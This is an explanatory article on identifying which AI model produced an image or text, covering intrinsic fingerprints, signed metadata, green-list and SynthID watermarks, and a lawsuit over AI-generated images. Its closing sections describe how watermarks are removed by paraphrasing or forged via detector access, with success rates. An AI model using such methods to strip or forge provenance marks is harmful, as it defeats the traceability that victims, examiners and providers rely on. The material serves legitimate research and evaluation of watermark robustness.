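# Identifying which AI model produced an output: intrinsic fingerprints and attached watermarks compared

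## What it means to identify the model behind an output

Model attribution means naming the AI model, model family or company that produced a given image, text or other output. It differs from detection, which only separates AI output from photographs and human writing. Two kinds of evidence can support an attribution: watermarks and intrinsic fingerprints. A watermark is a hidden signal that a provider adds to its model's outputs and that a matching detector can read. An intrinsic fingerprint is a statistical pattern that occurs in a model's outputs without anyone adding it.

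A lawsuit in California shows why it matters which model produced an output, and how easily the answer can change. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexually explicit images that a friend of one of them had allegedly made from ordinary photographs. The plaintiffs, citing law enforcement, claimed that he used an unnamed app running on xAI's technology rather than using xAI's chatbot, Grok, directly (Huo, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, 2026). They said the app served as a "cut-out or middleman" (Fortune, 2026). In July they amended the complaint to add a second defendant, Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, saying that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools" (Michigan Public, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse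 material*, 2026).

These are all allegations, and the press accounts don't make clear whether the plaintiffs have dropped the earlier claim about the app. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, describes one class of victims for images made through Grok and another for images from apps built on Stability AI's models, which suggests they may have dropped it.

### Four questions about one image

Nobody appears to dispute that AI made the Tennessee images, but in other cases that is the main point of dispute. In late 2026, pictures circulated that seemed to show President Trump kissing an aide on a golf course. Two general-purpose detectors rated them real, one of them at 93%. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reports that a reader for SynthID, a watermarking system from Google DeepMind, then found a mark tying the pictures to OpenAI's tools. Identifying the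 provider had settled whether AI made the pictures, although one would expect to answer those questions in the opposite order. Novak also describes a congressman's holiday photograph that carried the SynthID mark. The congressman explained that he had only used AI to obscure some family pictures in the background. A mark can show that an AI tool processed a file, but this doesn't mean that the scene never happened.

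Researchers disagree about whether attribution, identifying which model produced an output, is harder than detection, identifying that some model did. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) treats attribution as harder because a test must tell similar models apart. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) points out that detection depends on flaws that generated images share, and that the visible ones become less reliable as models improve. Attribution needs only traces, visible or not, that are consistent within one source and differ between sources. Much of the disagreement is resolved by specifying whether the examiner has a complete list of candidate models, since attribution can be easier than detection when there is one.

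The Tennessee plaintiffs most need to know which provider an image came from, but an image without a mark can rarely establish that alone. A trace in the pixels comes from a model, and linking that model to a company requires other facts, such as who ran it and under what licence. Stability AI publishes the weights of its models (the learned numbers that make up a model), so anyone can run a copy, and the company generally can't see what users ask for. If the app ran on such a copy, "the provider" could mean Stability AI, the app's maker, or someone who modified the copy in between.

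The next question is which family the model belongs to. A family is a base model and its descendants. Livne and colleagues describe a few dozen to a few hundred base models, each with many derivatives. Many of these are fine-tunes, which are copies trained further on new data. Public platforms host hundreds of thousands of these variants. When the classifier built by Livne and colleagues makes a mistake, it mostly confuses members of the same family. Identifying only the family is still useful. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) describes it as a way to narrow the search to a few candidates. Some researchers choose to stop at this level and name only the architecture, as *BOSC* (2024) notes.

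The version of the model that produced an image could be important in this lawsuit. Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered explicit material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. The plaintiffs allege that the company loosened that restriction in its next release because users disliked it. Stability AI rejects any suggestion that safety is not a top priority. An image from version 2 would therefore support a different argument about negligence than an image from its successor.

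The evidence can sometimes identify the specific version of a model. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) distinguished six closely related checkpoints, or saved states, of one face generator with 98.83% accuracy, using sample images from all six. An app maker's private fine-tune would not be among the known candidates, and Livne and colleagues found that their classifier confidently assigned unseen fine-tunes to a related model it had been trained to recognize. An examiner in the Tennessee case should likewise expect a result that quite possibly identifies the right family but names the wrong version with high confidence.

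### Closed-set attribution, open-set attribution and source verification

A closed-set test picks one name from a fixed list of candidates and assumes that the true source is on the list. Formally, it is a function *f* that assigns every image *x* one of the labels 1 to *K*. Suppose an examiner trains such a test on sample images from Grok and several Stable Diffusion releases. The test will attribute each disputed image to one of these models, even if the app ran on a third company's model. *Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026) explains that a closed-set classifier may force images from unseen generators into a known class. The result is therefore conditional ("if the source is one of these, it is most likely this one"), and a defence lawyer would challenge the assumption that the source is on the list.

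Open-set attribution permits the answer "none of the known models". In Infantino and colleagues' version, the test computes a second score, *s*(*x*), which should be higher for images from sources outside the training samples. The test returns "unknown" if *s*(*x*) is above a threshold τ, and *f*(*x*) as before otherwise. In the Tennessee case, such a test could return "unknown" instead of "Grok" for an image from a third company's model.

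Recognising that an output came from a model not on the list is hard. On synthetic faces, Infantino and colleagues' system named the correct generator 96.73% of the time when the source was on the list, but its balanced accuracy at sorting known sources from unknown ones was only 71.25%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two groups, so random guessing would score 50%. *BOSC* attributes the difficulty to generators differing only in faint statistical artefacts, whereas an ordinary image classifier can use large differences in content, like those between cats and dogs, to recognise that an object is unfamiliar. According to *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), papers also often conflate the closed-set and open-set settings, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which setting it came from.

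Infantino and colleagues take the images rejected as "unknown" and group them by similarity, and the groups largely match the true generators. An investigator could in principle use these groups to link images from two cases to the same unidentified tool.

In source verification, the examiner tests whether an image came from one named model, such as a particular Stable Diffusion release, and the test returns "accept" or "reject". Yao and Juarez study this form in *SPRINT* with a different dispute in mind, in which a provider has one version of a model audited, then secretly serves a cheaper one under the same name. They consider verification harder than choosing from a list of models, because the examiner may have samples only from the claimed model and must set the threshold without samples from others. For the Tennessee plaintiffs, an "accept" would mean that the image is consistent with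 that release, though a close relative of the release might also have passed.

### Who can produce each kind of evidence, and who can read it

A watermark must be added in advance by someone who controls the generation of the output, either by training the model to add it or by adjusting each output as the model produces it. Reading the watermark requires the matching detector and often a key, which is secret information needed to write or read the mark. A provider can keep the detector private or make it public. Many providers also attach signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record of origin that accompanies the file but is separate from the image or text.

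Watermarks would probably not help in the Tennessee case, because an image without one fits both versions of the complaint. Huo reported in March 2026 that images from Google and OpenAI carried watermarks but that xAI had not adopted such a standard. Stability AI's open weights make it much easier for users to strip out restrictions, as Michigan Public notes, and users could presumably remove a watermarking step in the same way.

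In a fingerprint test, the examiner gathers sample outputs from each candidate model, trains a classifier or some other statistical test on them, and applies it to the disputed item. Yao and Juarez stress in *SPRINT* that this requires no access to the model's internals and no cooperation from the provider. It does require samples, which an outsider may be unable to get if the model is private or withdrawn. By default, anyone with the samples can build a test and check for the fingerprint, but an examiner can make a test private by building it around a key, as *SPRINT* does.

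Specialists call the fingerprint approach passive and the watermark approach active. In *What is in the black box?*, Furon explains that passive forensics examines a trained and deployed model without changing it, while active watermarking involves a model specially trained to be identifiable. Furon's passive experiments used image classifiers, and he considers their results evidence but not proof because the error rate isn't guaranteed. A watermark detector can have a firmer statistical basis because its designer chose the signal. But Livne and colleagues observe that most images in circulation carry no watermark, so only the passive approach is available for them.

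### Removal, forgery and false attribution

Removal means changing an output so that a test no longer attributes it to its true source. Forgery means making a test attribute an output to a chosen source that did not produce it. Yao and Juarez define both formally in *Smudged Fingerprints*. Let *F* be the test, *x* an image from model *y*, and *x′* the attacker's altered copy, which must stay within a set distance of *x* so that the image is not visibly degraded. Removal succeeds if *F*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. Forgery succeeds if *F*(*x′*) = *t*, where *t* is a model other than *y* that the attacker picked in advance. Forgery is the narrower goal, because any wrong attribution counts as removal. An attacker who can inspect the test is called white-box, and one who cannot is called black-box.

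A false attribution occurs when a test assigns an output to a model that did not make it, which can happen without an attacker. A test's false attribution rate for a given model is the share of outputs not made by that model that the test assigns to it. How strongly a match supports an attribution also depends on the likelihood ratio and the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one model made the output than if another did. The base rate is the share of examined outputs that the model made. When the base rate is low, even a small false attribution rate can produce more wrong matches than right ones.

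The table follows one provider, A, through the ways a test can fail.

| Failure | What happened | Result of the test | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A's model made the image and someone altered it to hide that | Another model, "unknown", or no mark found | The person in the image, who loses the lead to its maker |
| Forgery | Another model or a camera made the image and someone altered it to implicate A | A | Provider A; also the photographer, if the picture was real |
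| False attribution | Another model or a camera made the image and nobody interfered | A | Provider A, and any customer of A who comes under suspicion |
| Missed attribution | A's model made the image and nobody set out to hide it, though ordinary compression or cropping may have weakened the trace | Another model, "unknown", or no mark found | The person in the image, as with removal |

Which failure matters most depends on who relies on the result. The Tennessee plaintiffs have most to fear from removal, whereas Stability AI, if it had nothing to do with the app, would have most to fear from forgery and false attribution. In a closed-set test, removal also causes false attribution. Because the test cannot return "unknown", it always attributes the image to another model when removal succeeds, even if the attacker only wanted to hide the source. According to Yao and Juarez, these attributions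 usually have low confidence.

### Other meanings of the same words

"Fingerprint" has two other common uses in this literature. Some papers use it for a watermark that a provider embeds to identify each user, so that a leaked output can be traced to an account. Others use it for secret prompts that prove ownership of a stolen model. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few chosen inputs, then tries those inputs on the suspected copy. Furon calls these secret pairs of inputs and answers a watermark, and reserves "fingerprint" for the pattern of a model's answers to ordinary inputs. Both techniques identify a model by querying it. Someone who has only a finished image or text can't do this, so an intrinsic fingerprint has to be found in the output itself.

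The meaning of "black-box" shifts in a similar way. In the title of Livne and colleagues' paper, it means that the examiner sees the image but not the generator's internals. A black-box attacker is someone who cannot see inside the detector, but who may well have a copy of the generator's weights.

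## Attaching and reading marks that name the source

A provider can place a mark of origin alongside an output, add it to the finished output, or embed it during generation. The choice affects who can read the mark later and whether it survives a screenshot or a light edit.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the industry body behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Companies usually call a C2PA record a Content Credential.

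Suppose provider A's image generator produces a PNG file. A's software writes a short record stating which tool made the file. It then computes a hash of the image data, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds the hash to the record. It signs the record with a private key that only A holds, then stores the record and signature in the file, along with a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to A. To check the file, a reader's software verifies the certificate, verifies the signature with the public key, and recomputes the hash to check that it matches the one in the record. If all three checks succeed, A signed the record and nobody has changed the image since.

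A public key can verify signatures but can't create them, so A can let everyone read its records without helping anyone forge them. The record is readable data, so it can name a provider, a product or an exact model version. The signer decides how much to disclose. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that the credential in a Claude file states only that Claude was involved in producing the file.

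The record is easy to lose because it is stored beside the picture's pixels, and a screenshot copies only the pixels. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion and re-saving as other ways to lose it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, a description of Google DeepMind's image watermark, that people often strip metadata by accident. A file without a credential may therefore have come from a camera, from a generator that doesn't attach credentials, or from one that does, if the credential was later lost. Watermarks address this by putting the signal into the content.

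### Green lists

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Software converts the logits to probabilities and draws one token at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed using a secret key to change the logits just before each draw.

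1. The software runs the model as usual and gets the logits.
2. It combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. With that generator it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, converts the logits to probabilities and draws.

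The split changes from token to token, so no token is green throughout a text and a reader sees nothing odd. Adding δ = 2 to a green token's logit multiplies its weight by e², about 7.4. If two tokens were equally likely and only one is green, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the red token started at 99%, its probability falls only to 93%. The bias therefore affects the output mainly where the model has more than one likely option, which protects the quality of the text.

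To read the mark, an examiner needs the text, the key and the rule for splitting text into tokens, but not the model. The examiner recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green a fraction γ of the time. With *G* green tokens out of *T*, the test statistic is

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the gap between the observed and expected counts, measured in standard deviations. For a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the variance is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50. If the examiner finds 130 green tokens, z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.24. Text written without the watermark would score at least this high about once in 90,000 passages under the normal approximation, or about once in 75,000 by an exact binomial calculation. This is how often unmarked text would score this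 high, not the probability that this passage is unmarked, which also depends on the base rate.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of z = 4, which gives a false attribution rate of about 3 in 100,000. A 200-token passage then needs at least 129 green tokens to pass. In their experiment with a small open model, OPT-1.3B, and δ = 2, watermarked passages of that length averaged 159.5 green tokens, or a z of about 8.4, and 98.4% of them passed. A count of 130 is therefore lower than usual for an unedited watermarked passage. It would be more common if someone had edited the text or if the model had had little choice of words.

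Some human writing can also score high by accident. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count each repeated pair only once.

The provider must also decide how many previous tokens to combine with the key. With only one, an outsider who collects enough output could work out parts of the lists by counting which words often follow others. Using more tokens makes this much harder, but a single edited word changes the lists at several later positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three tokens for the basic scheme.

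### Short and predictable text

If the share of green tokens stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length. At 65% green, as in the example, z = 0.3√*T*.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.34 | 1 in 11 |
| 40 | 26 | 1.90 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in 1 billion |

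With this share of green tokens, a 40-token social media post is useless as evidence, but two pages of prose would be nearly conclusive evidence that somebody used the key. A stronger bias toward green tokens makes shorter passages sufficient. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a 36-token passage with 28 green tokens, compared with 9 expected by chance, which gives a z-score above 7.

Detecting a watermark depends as much on how predictable the text is as on its length. After "Barack" the model will write "Obama" whatever that token's colour, so the token is no more likely to be green than in human writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use spike entropy, *S*, to measure how much choice the model had. For a probability vector *p* and a constant *m*, *S* is the sum over all tokens of *p*ₖ/(1 + *mp*ₖ). It is near 1 when many tokens are plausible and falls to 1/(1 + *m*) when only one is.

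"A Watermark for Large Language Models" proves that the expected number of green tokens in a watermarked passage is at least a constant times *S* × *T*, where *S* is the average spike entropy and *T* is the number of tokens. When half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the watermark adds 2 to each green token's logit (δ = 2), the constant is about 0.88 and *m*, the modulus used to calculate *S*, is about 0.76. In the experiment *S* averaged 0.807, so the expected count was at least about 142 green tokens out of 200. For completely predictable text *S* is 1/(1 + *m*), or about 0.57, which lowers the bound to 100, the number expected in unmarked text. The watermark then leaves no signal, and a longer passage of the same kind would not help.

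The misses in the experiment fit this account. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of passages with the lowest spike entropy, the test detected all the rest. A passage about the Bee Gees, which the model could have continued in many ways, scored 12.73, while a local sports report that the model had memorised almost word for word scored −1.13. Computer code, quotations and standard forms have the same problem. It also makes the least sense to ask who wrote these texts, since a person would have produced much the same words.

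### SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models. SynthID-Text also starts from a seed made from the key and the previous four tokens, but it changes how the software draws from the probabilities, without changing the model's logits.

The draw works like a knockout tournament. In a small version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's distribution, so a likely token usually appears several times. The seed defines three scoring functions, *g*₁ to *g*₃, which each assign every token a pseudorandom 0 or 1. The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher *g*₁ advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The four winners then compete the same way on *g*₂, and the remaining two on *g*₃. The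 winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Drawing 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, would be impractical, so a faster version works directly on the probabilities.

The examiner recomputes the scoring functions at every position and averages the scores of the tokens that appear. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. Watermarked text averages higher because tokens with a score of 1 are more likely to be selected.

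In the first round, if the two candidates in a pair are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do, so it scores 1 three times in four. If they are the same token, choosing between them has no effect, and the winner scores 1 half the time. The expected score is therefore 1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4, where *c* is the chance that two draws give the same token. This is 0.75 when the model has very many options, 0.625 when it has two equally good ones and 0.5 when it has one. Later rounds add less because each round reduces the choice left for the next.

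With two candidates per match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortionary. The watermark therefore shouldn't make Gemini favour particular words, and users who rated nearly 20 million live responses showed no sign of noticing a loss of quality. Using more than two candidates per match makes the mark easier to detect but distorts the text.

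Larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, and training on human feedback narrows the range further. Both effects weaken any watermark that depends on having several plausible words to choose from, including SynthID-Text. If the trend continues, examiners will need longer passages from newer models to detect a watermark with the same confidence.

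Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic describes the same limits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice. When Claude only corrects someone's punctuation, its corrections may be too few for a detector to register. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. A positive result therefore identifies the system that chose the words, which may not be the author in the ordinary sense.

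### Marks in finished pixels

SynthID's image watermark works very differently from its text watermark. An image model doesn't produce a sequence of word choices, so Google DeepMind adds the watermark after the image is complete. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to the pixels, and a second, the decoder, looks for those changes.

The developers train the two networks together. In each training step, the encoder receives an image *x* and a random string of bits *c*, called the payload, and returns a slightly altered image *f*(*x*, *c*). The training software then applies a random everyday edit τ, such as cropping, compression or a colour filter, and the decoder *g* tries to recover *c* from the edited image. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average error between *g*(τ(*f*(*x*, *c*))) and *c*, while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*, *c*)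 below a limit ε. The networks learn a pattern that survives the edits used in training and depends on the content of each image.

SynthID's decoder scores whether an image carries a watermark and reads the payload separately, whereas many other systems combine the two tasks. The decoder can therefore still detect the watermark in a damaged image whose payload is no longer legible. An examiner would then learn that a SynthID user made or edited the image, but not which user.

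Gowal and colleagues turn the presence score into a decision by comparing it with the scores of a large set of unmarked images. If the set has *n* images and *r* of them score at least as high as the disputed image, the disputed image's p-value is (1 + *r*)/(*n* + 1). With 9,999 unmarked images and 9 such scores, the p-value is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. A second comparison, with images known to carry the mark, lets the operator return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. The method needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the comparison images must resemble the disputed one.

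Google chose to add the mark after generation mainly for practical reasons. One encoder can serve all of Google's image models, present and future, and one decoder can read all their marks. However, the encoder has to alter a finished picture. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten percentage points of chance. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues say that an operator can leave such content unmarked. The absence of a mark is therefore weaker evidence of origin for a flat logo than for a photorealistic scene.

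### Marks in the starting noise

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the prompt. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain how a provider can mark the starting noise instead of altering the finished picture. The provider uses a key to influence the noise rather than drawing it purely at random, and the model then generates the picture from it as usual.

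To read the mark, the examiner runs the process backwards. Some samplers (the procedures that remove the noise) are deterministic, and software can reverse them to estimate the noise a finished image started from. Anyone with a suitable diffusion model can do this step, called inversion, without the prompt or the key, but only the holder of the key can check the recovered noise for the mark. The recovery is never exact, and it gets worse if someone has compressed or resized the image or if the examiner uses a different model from the one that made it.

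Tree-Ring, an early scheme of this type, writes a fixed pattern into the noise. The provider applies a Fourier transform, which re-expresses the noise as a sum of waves, and overwrites some of the values with a pattern of concentric rings. The provider then reverses the transform to get noise that looks ordinary. To check for the mark, the examiner inverts the image, applies the transform again and measures how far the values in the ring area are from the pattern. Using rings helps the examiner detect the mark in a rotated image, because rotating a ring leaves it unchanged.

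Gaussian Shading can store a longer message. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Gaussian Shading encrypts a message so that its bits look random, then uses each bit to set the sign of one number. The size of each number stays random. A 256-bit message fits 64 times into the 16,384 signs, and the examiner makes up for poor inversion by taking a majority vote over the 64 copies of each bit. Even if the examiner recovers only 70% of the signs correctly, the vote gets a given bit wrong less than once in 2,000 times, provided the errors are independent.

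Both schemes reuse the same pattern from image to image, so an attacker can expose it by averaging many watermarked images. Two newer designs, the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++, choose new signs for every image in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. Wang and colleagues report that their own system, built on either design, accepts at least 99% of unaltered watermarked images at a false attribution rate of one in a million.

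Marks in the noise are less attractive than marks in the pixels for a company that wants to check most of the images on the web. Gowal and colleagues note that inversion takes a lot of computation, and they expect detection to run orders of magnitude more often than generation. Marks in the noise are also tied to the generator's architecture, so an examiner who doesn't know which model made an image may have to invert it with several candidates, whereas one SynthID decoder covers every participating model.

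### From "AI made this" to a name

A mark can name its source only if it contains a message identifying that source or if each source uses a different key. If every company used the same mark with no message, detecting it would show only that one of their AI tools had processed the file.

A message of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and each source needs its own, so telling *K* sources apart takes at least log₂ *K* bits. Five providers need 3 bits, a thousand model versions need 10 and a million customers need 20. The bits encode only a number, so somebody must also keep a register that links each number to a name. A reader without access to that register can tell only whether two images carry the same number.

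Gowal and colleagues say that SynthID's payload can distinguish between models and between customers who share the system. The version for outside partners, SynthID-O, holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. That is far more than it takes to identify a provider, but an examiner will misread some of the bits. The encoder can change a picture only so much before the change becomes visible. If it divides that change among more bits, each bit gets a weaker signal and an ordinary edit is more likely to flip it. A developer can accept the errors, store fewer bits or let the mark become more visible.

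Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with several published systems on 10,000 images, applying 30 kinds of everyday edits. Guessing would get half the bits right.

| System | Payload | Bits read correctly, edits of varying strength | Bits read correctly, edits at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 bits | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| WAM | 32 bits | 90.6% | 85.0% |
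| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 85.0% | 82.6% |

These are the developers' results for their own product. The systems compared also differ in age and purpose (VideoSeal is mainly for video), so comparing the rows can't isolate the effect of payload size. StegaStamp does illustrate the trade-off between robustness and image quality. It was among the best systems against noise and compression, but human raters found more visible flaws in its images than in those of any other system.

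At 99.6% accuracy per bit, an examiner would read all 136 bits correctly only about 57% of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the most heavily edited images, so the true share should be higher. The usual solution is to repeat the identifier. A 3-bit provider number fits into 136 bits 45 times, and a majority vote among the copies would easily survive the edits in the table. A 20-bit customer number fits only six times and has much less protection. An image watermark can therefore name the provider easily, but more specific identifiers need more bits and are harder to protect.

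For text, giving each source its own key makes more sense than encoding a message. Suppose a provider encodes a 7-bit number, enough for 128 sources, in the 200-token passage from the green-list example. Each bit gets about 28 tokens, which are biased towards green or red. With the same bias as before, an examiner would get all seven bits right only about 70% of the time. If each source has its own key instead, each test uses all 200 tokens, and the correct key still gives a z of about 4.24. However, the examiner has to run 128 tests, and each test adds a chance of an accidental match.

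Separate keys also limit what any one examiner can find out. Anthropic says its key can only show how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. Its test will not detect a watermark from another company's model, because that company has a different key and perhaps a different method. Someone with an anonymous text would have to consult each provider.

### What the public can check

Google has pushed its image watermark, SynthID, towards a shared standard. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, reports that by May 2026 it had been applied to more than 100 billion images and videos, up from 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier. OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs had agreed to adopt it. The chipmaker Nvidia had already adopted it, starting with videos from its Cosmos models, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*.

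Until the autumn of 2026 an ordinary user had to guess the provider before checking. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, notes that Google's Gemini app recognises only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website recognises only marks from OpenAI's. A positive result from either therefore identifies the provider, but a negative one does not rule out any other company. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, a web portal previously limited to selected testers, to everyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The portal reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

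Apple was due to follow "soon", and on 27 October Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that the company had begun adding the watermark. The update marks pictures from Apple's Image Playground app and some photographs that users edit with AI. More pictures of real scenes will therefore probably carry a mark, as the congressman's holiday photograph did.

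Google's pages suggest that the detector identifies a provider and not a model. The sample result on Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page flags a video as created or edited with Google AI. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows the full message, "This media was made with Google AI", which gives no model or version. Google DeepMind's page has no sample result for a partner's file. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) promises only to show whether content came from "Google AI or tools from our industry partners". A result for a partner's file could therefore name the company, such as OpenAI, or just say "a partner". The payload has room for a model name, so its absence from Google's sample reflects the company's choice of what to display more than a technical limit.

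The public detector does not accept text. Google DeepMind's page lists only image, video and audio files. When Google announced the portal in 2025, it was to accept text as well, according to Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated* (2025). Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, but the code doesn't help someone check a suspicious essay, because reading a provider's mark requires that provider's key.

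Most people also have no way to check text for Claude's watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic now applies the watermark to many models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, in part to comply with European law. On some older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Checking is in a private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that must check their own output. The public can, however, use a free tool to look up a Claude image's signed credential.

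## Testing marks against removal and forgery

In April 2026 a developer said that people could strip SynthID's marks from images or insert them into other pictures. Google denied it. Removal and forgery need separate evidence. Evidence of removal would have to show that Google's detector finds a mark in the original image but not in the altered one, and that the altered image still looks good. Evidence of forgery would have to show that the same detector finds a mark in an image that no SynthID user made or edited.

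### What a fair test specifies

Attacks differ most in what the attacker knows and can use. The weakest attacker has one marked output and does not know how the mark works. Others have thousands of outputs, a copy of the generator, or a detector they can test altered files on. A white-box attacker can also inspect the detector's internals. Google's public SynthID Detector lets an attacker check whether an alteration has worked, so a realistic test of that mark should assume the attacker has at least access to a detector.

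The outcome of an attack can depend on how much access the attacker has to the detector. In *PP-Mark*, Ko and Kim (2026) forged six published image watermarks using full access to their detectors. All six detectors accepted every forged picture, although the changes were too small to see. Ko and Kim also tried to remove their own system's mark by querying its detector without access to its internals. The attack pushed the mark's score below the threshold but ruined the picture.

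A removal test needs a quality requirement, because deleting a file also removes its mark. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on text watermarks. They counted a removal as a full success only if the detector no longer found the mark and a second language model, acting as judge, rated the new text at least 3 out of 5.

A detector's operator chooses what rate of false attribution to accept on unmarked outputs, and a stricter setting makes forgery harder but removal easier. For example, a 200-token passage might have 160 green tokens, about the average in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment. At a setting of 1%, the passage needs 117 green tokens to count as marked, so an attacker has to reduce that count by 44. At the stricter threshold of z = 4, it needs 129, so a reduction of 32 is enough. Li and colleagues aim for 1%, as do Ko and Kim, while Wang and colleagues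 use one in a million, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

The success rate of a removal attack also depends on how many outputs had a readable mark to begin with. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 passages that continued web text and carried a SynthID-Text mark. The detector had found the mark in 192 of them. After rewriting, it no longer found the mark in 178 of them, and 170 of those passed the quality check, a success rate of 85% across all 200 passages. With a different set of prompts, the rate was only 52%, because the detector had found the mark in just 113 of 200 passages before rewriting. Rewriting removed all but one of those marks.

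### Removing marks from text

Ordinary editing weakens a green-list mark gradually. Because each green list depends on earlier tokens, a single edit disturbs two positions if the scheme uses one seeding token and four if it uses three. A disturbed position has an even chance of being green, as in unmarked text. In the passage with 160 green tokens, an editor who knew nothing about the lists would have to disturb about 107 positions to bring z below 4. That takes roughly 54 scattered edits with one seeding token and 27 with three, and proofreading rarely involves that many.

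A language model can replace almost all the words in a passage at once. Li and colleagues tested five removal attacks on six text watermarks, using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table averages their results for two of the watermarks, with 100 web-text prompts per model. The "removed" columns count only passages whose mark was readable before the attack, while the "quality kept" columns count all passages.

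| Attack | Access to the provider's system | Green list: removed | Green list: removed, quality kept | SynthID-Text: removed | SynthID-Text: removed, quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a general language model | None | 79% | 69% | 89% | 82% |
| Paraphrase by a specialised model | None | 80% | 65% | 78% | 65% |
| Rewriting only the most suspicious stretches | None | 87% | 53% | 86% | 57% |
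| Searching through many candidate rewrites | The original prompt | 68% | 33% | 85% | 44% |
| Editing word by word | The prompt and the model's token scores | 57% (two models) | 30% (two models) | 95% | 29% |

Plain rewriting is the most successful attack when the resulting text must also pass a quality check, even though it needs no access. The mark consists of word choices, and the rewriting model makes those choices again. The word-by-word attack had the most access and removed the SynthID-Text mark almost every time, but it usually left poor text. On two of the models, it removed 186 of 191 marks, but only 49 of the results passed the quality check. Rewriting still succeeded 77% of the time on those two models when Li and colleagues raised the passing score to 4.

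These numbers warrant caution because software judged quality, with no independent human raters. The SynthID-Text results also come from an open-source implementation running on small open models, so Gemini's own mark could do better or worse.

Rewriting can also replace one attribution with another. If a provider marks its models' text, a rewrite by one of those models, such as a translation by Claude, carries that provider's mark, and an examiner learns nothing about the model that wrote the original.

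An attacker can also try to learn how the scheme works before removing the mark. Li and colleagues tested five attacks of this kind on green lists in one open model. The best one removed the mark and preserved the text's quality in 60% to 83% of passages, depending on the watermark's configuration. The best attack that used no knowledge of the scheme did so in 59% to 80%. With about 100 passages per test, most of the differences between the two could be chance, though the informed attack was 13 points ahead in one configuration. The other four informed attacks did clearly worse than ordinary paraphrase. Paraphrase worked better against lists seeded with three tokens (80%) than against lists seeded with one (about 60%), as expected from the arithmetic for scattered edits.

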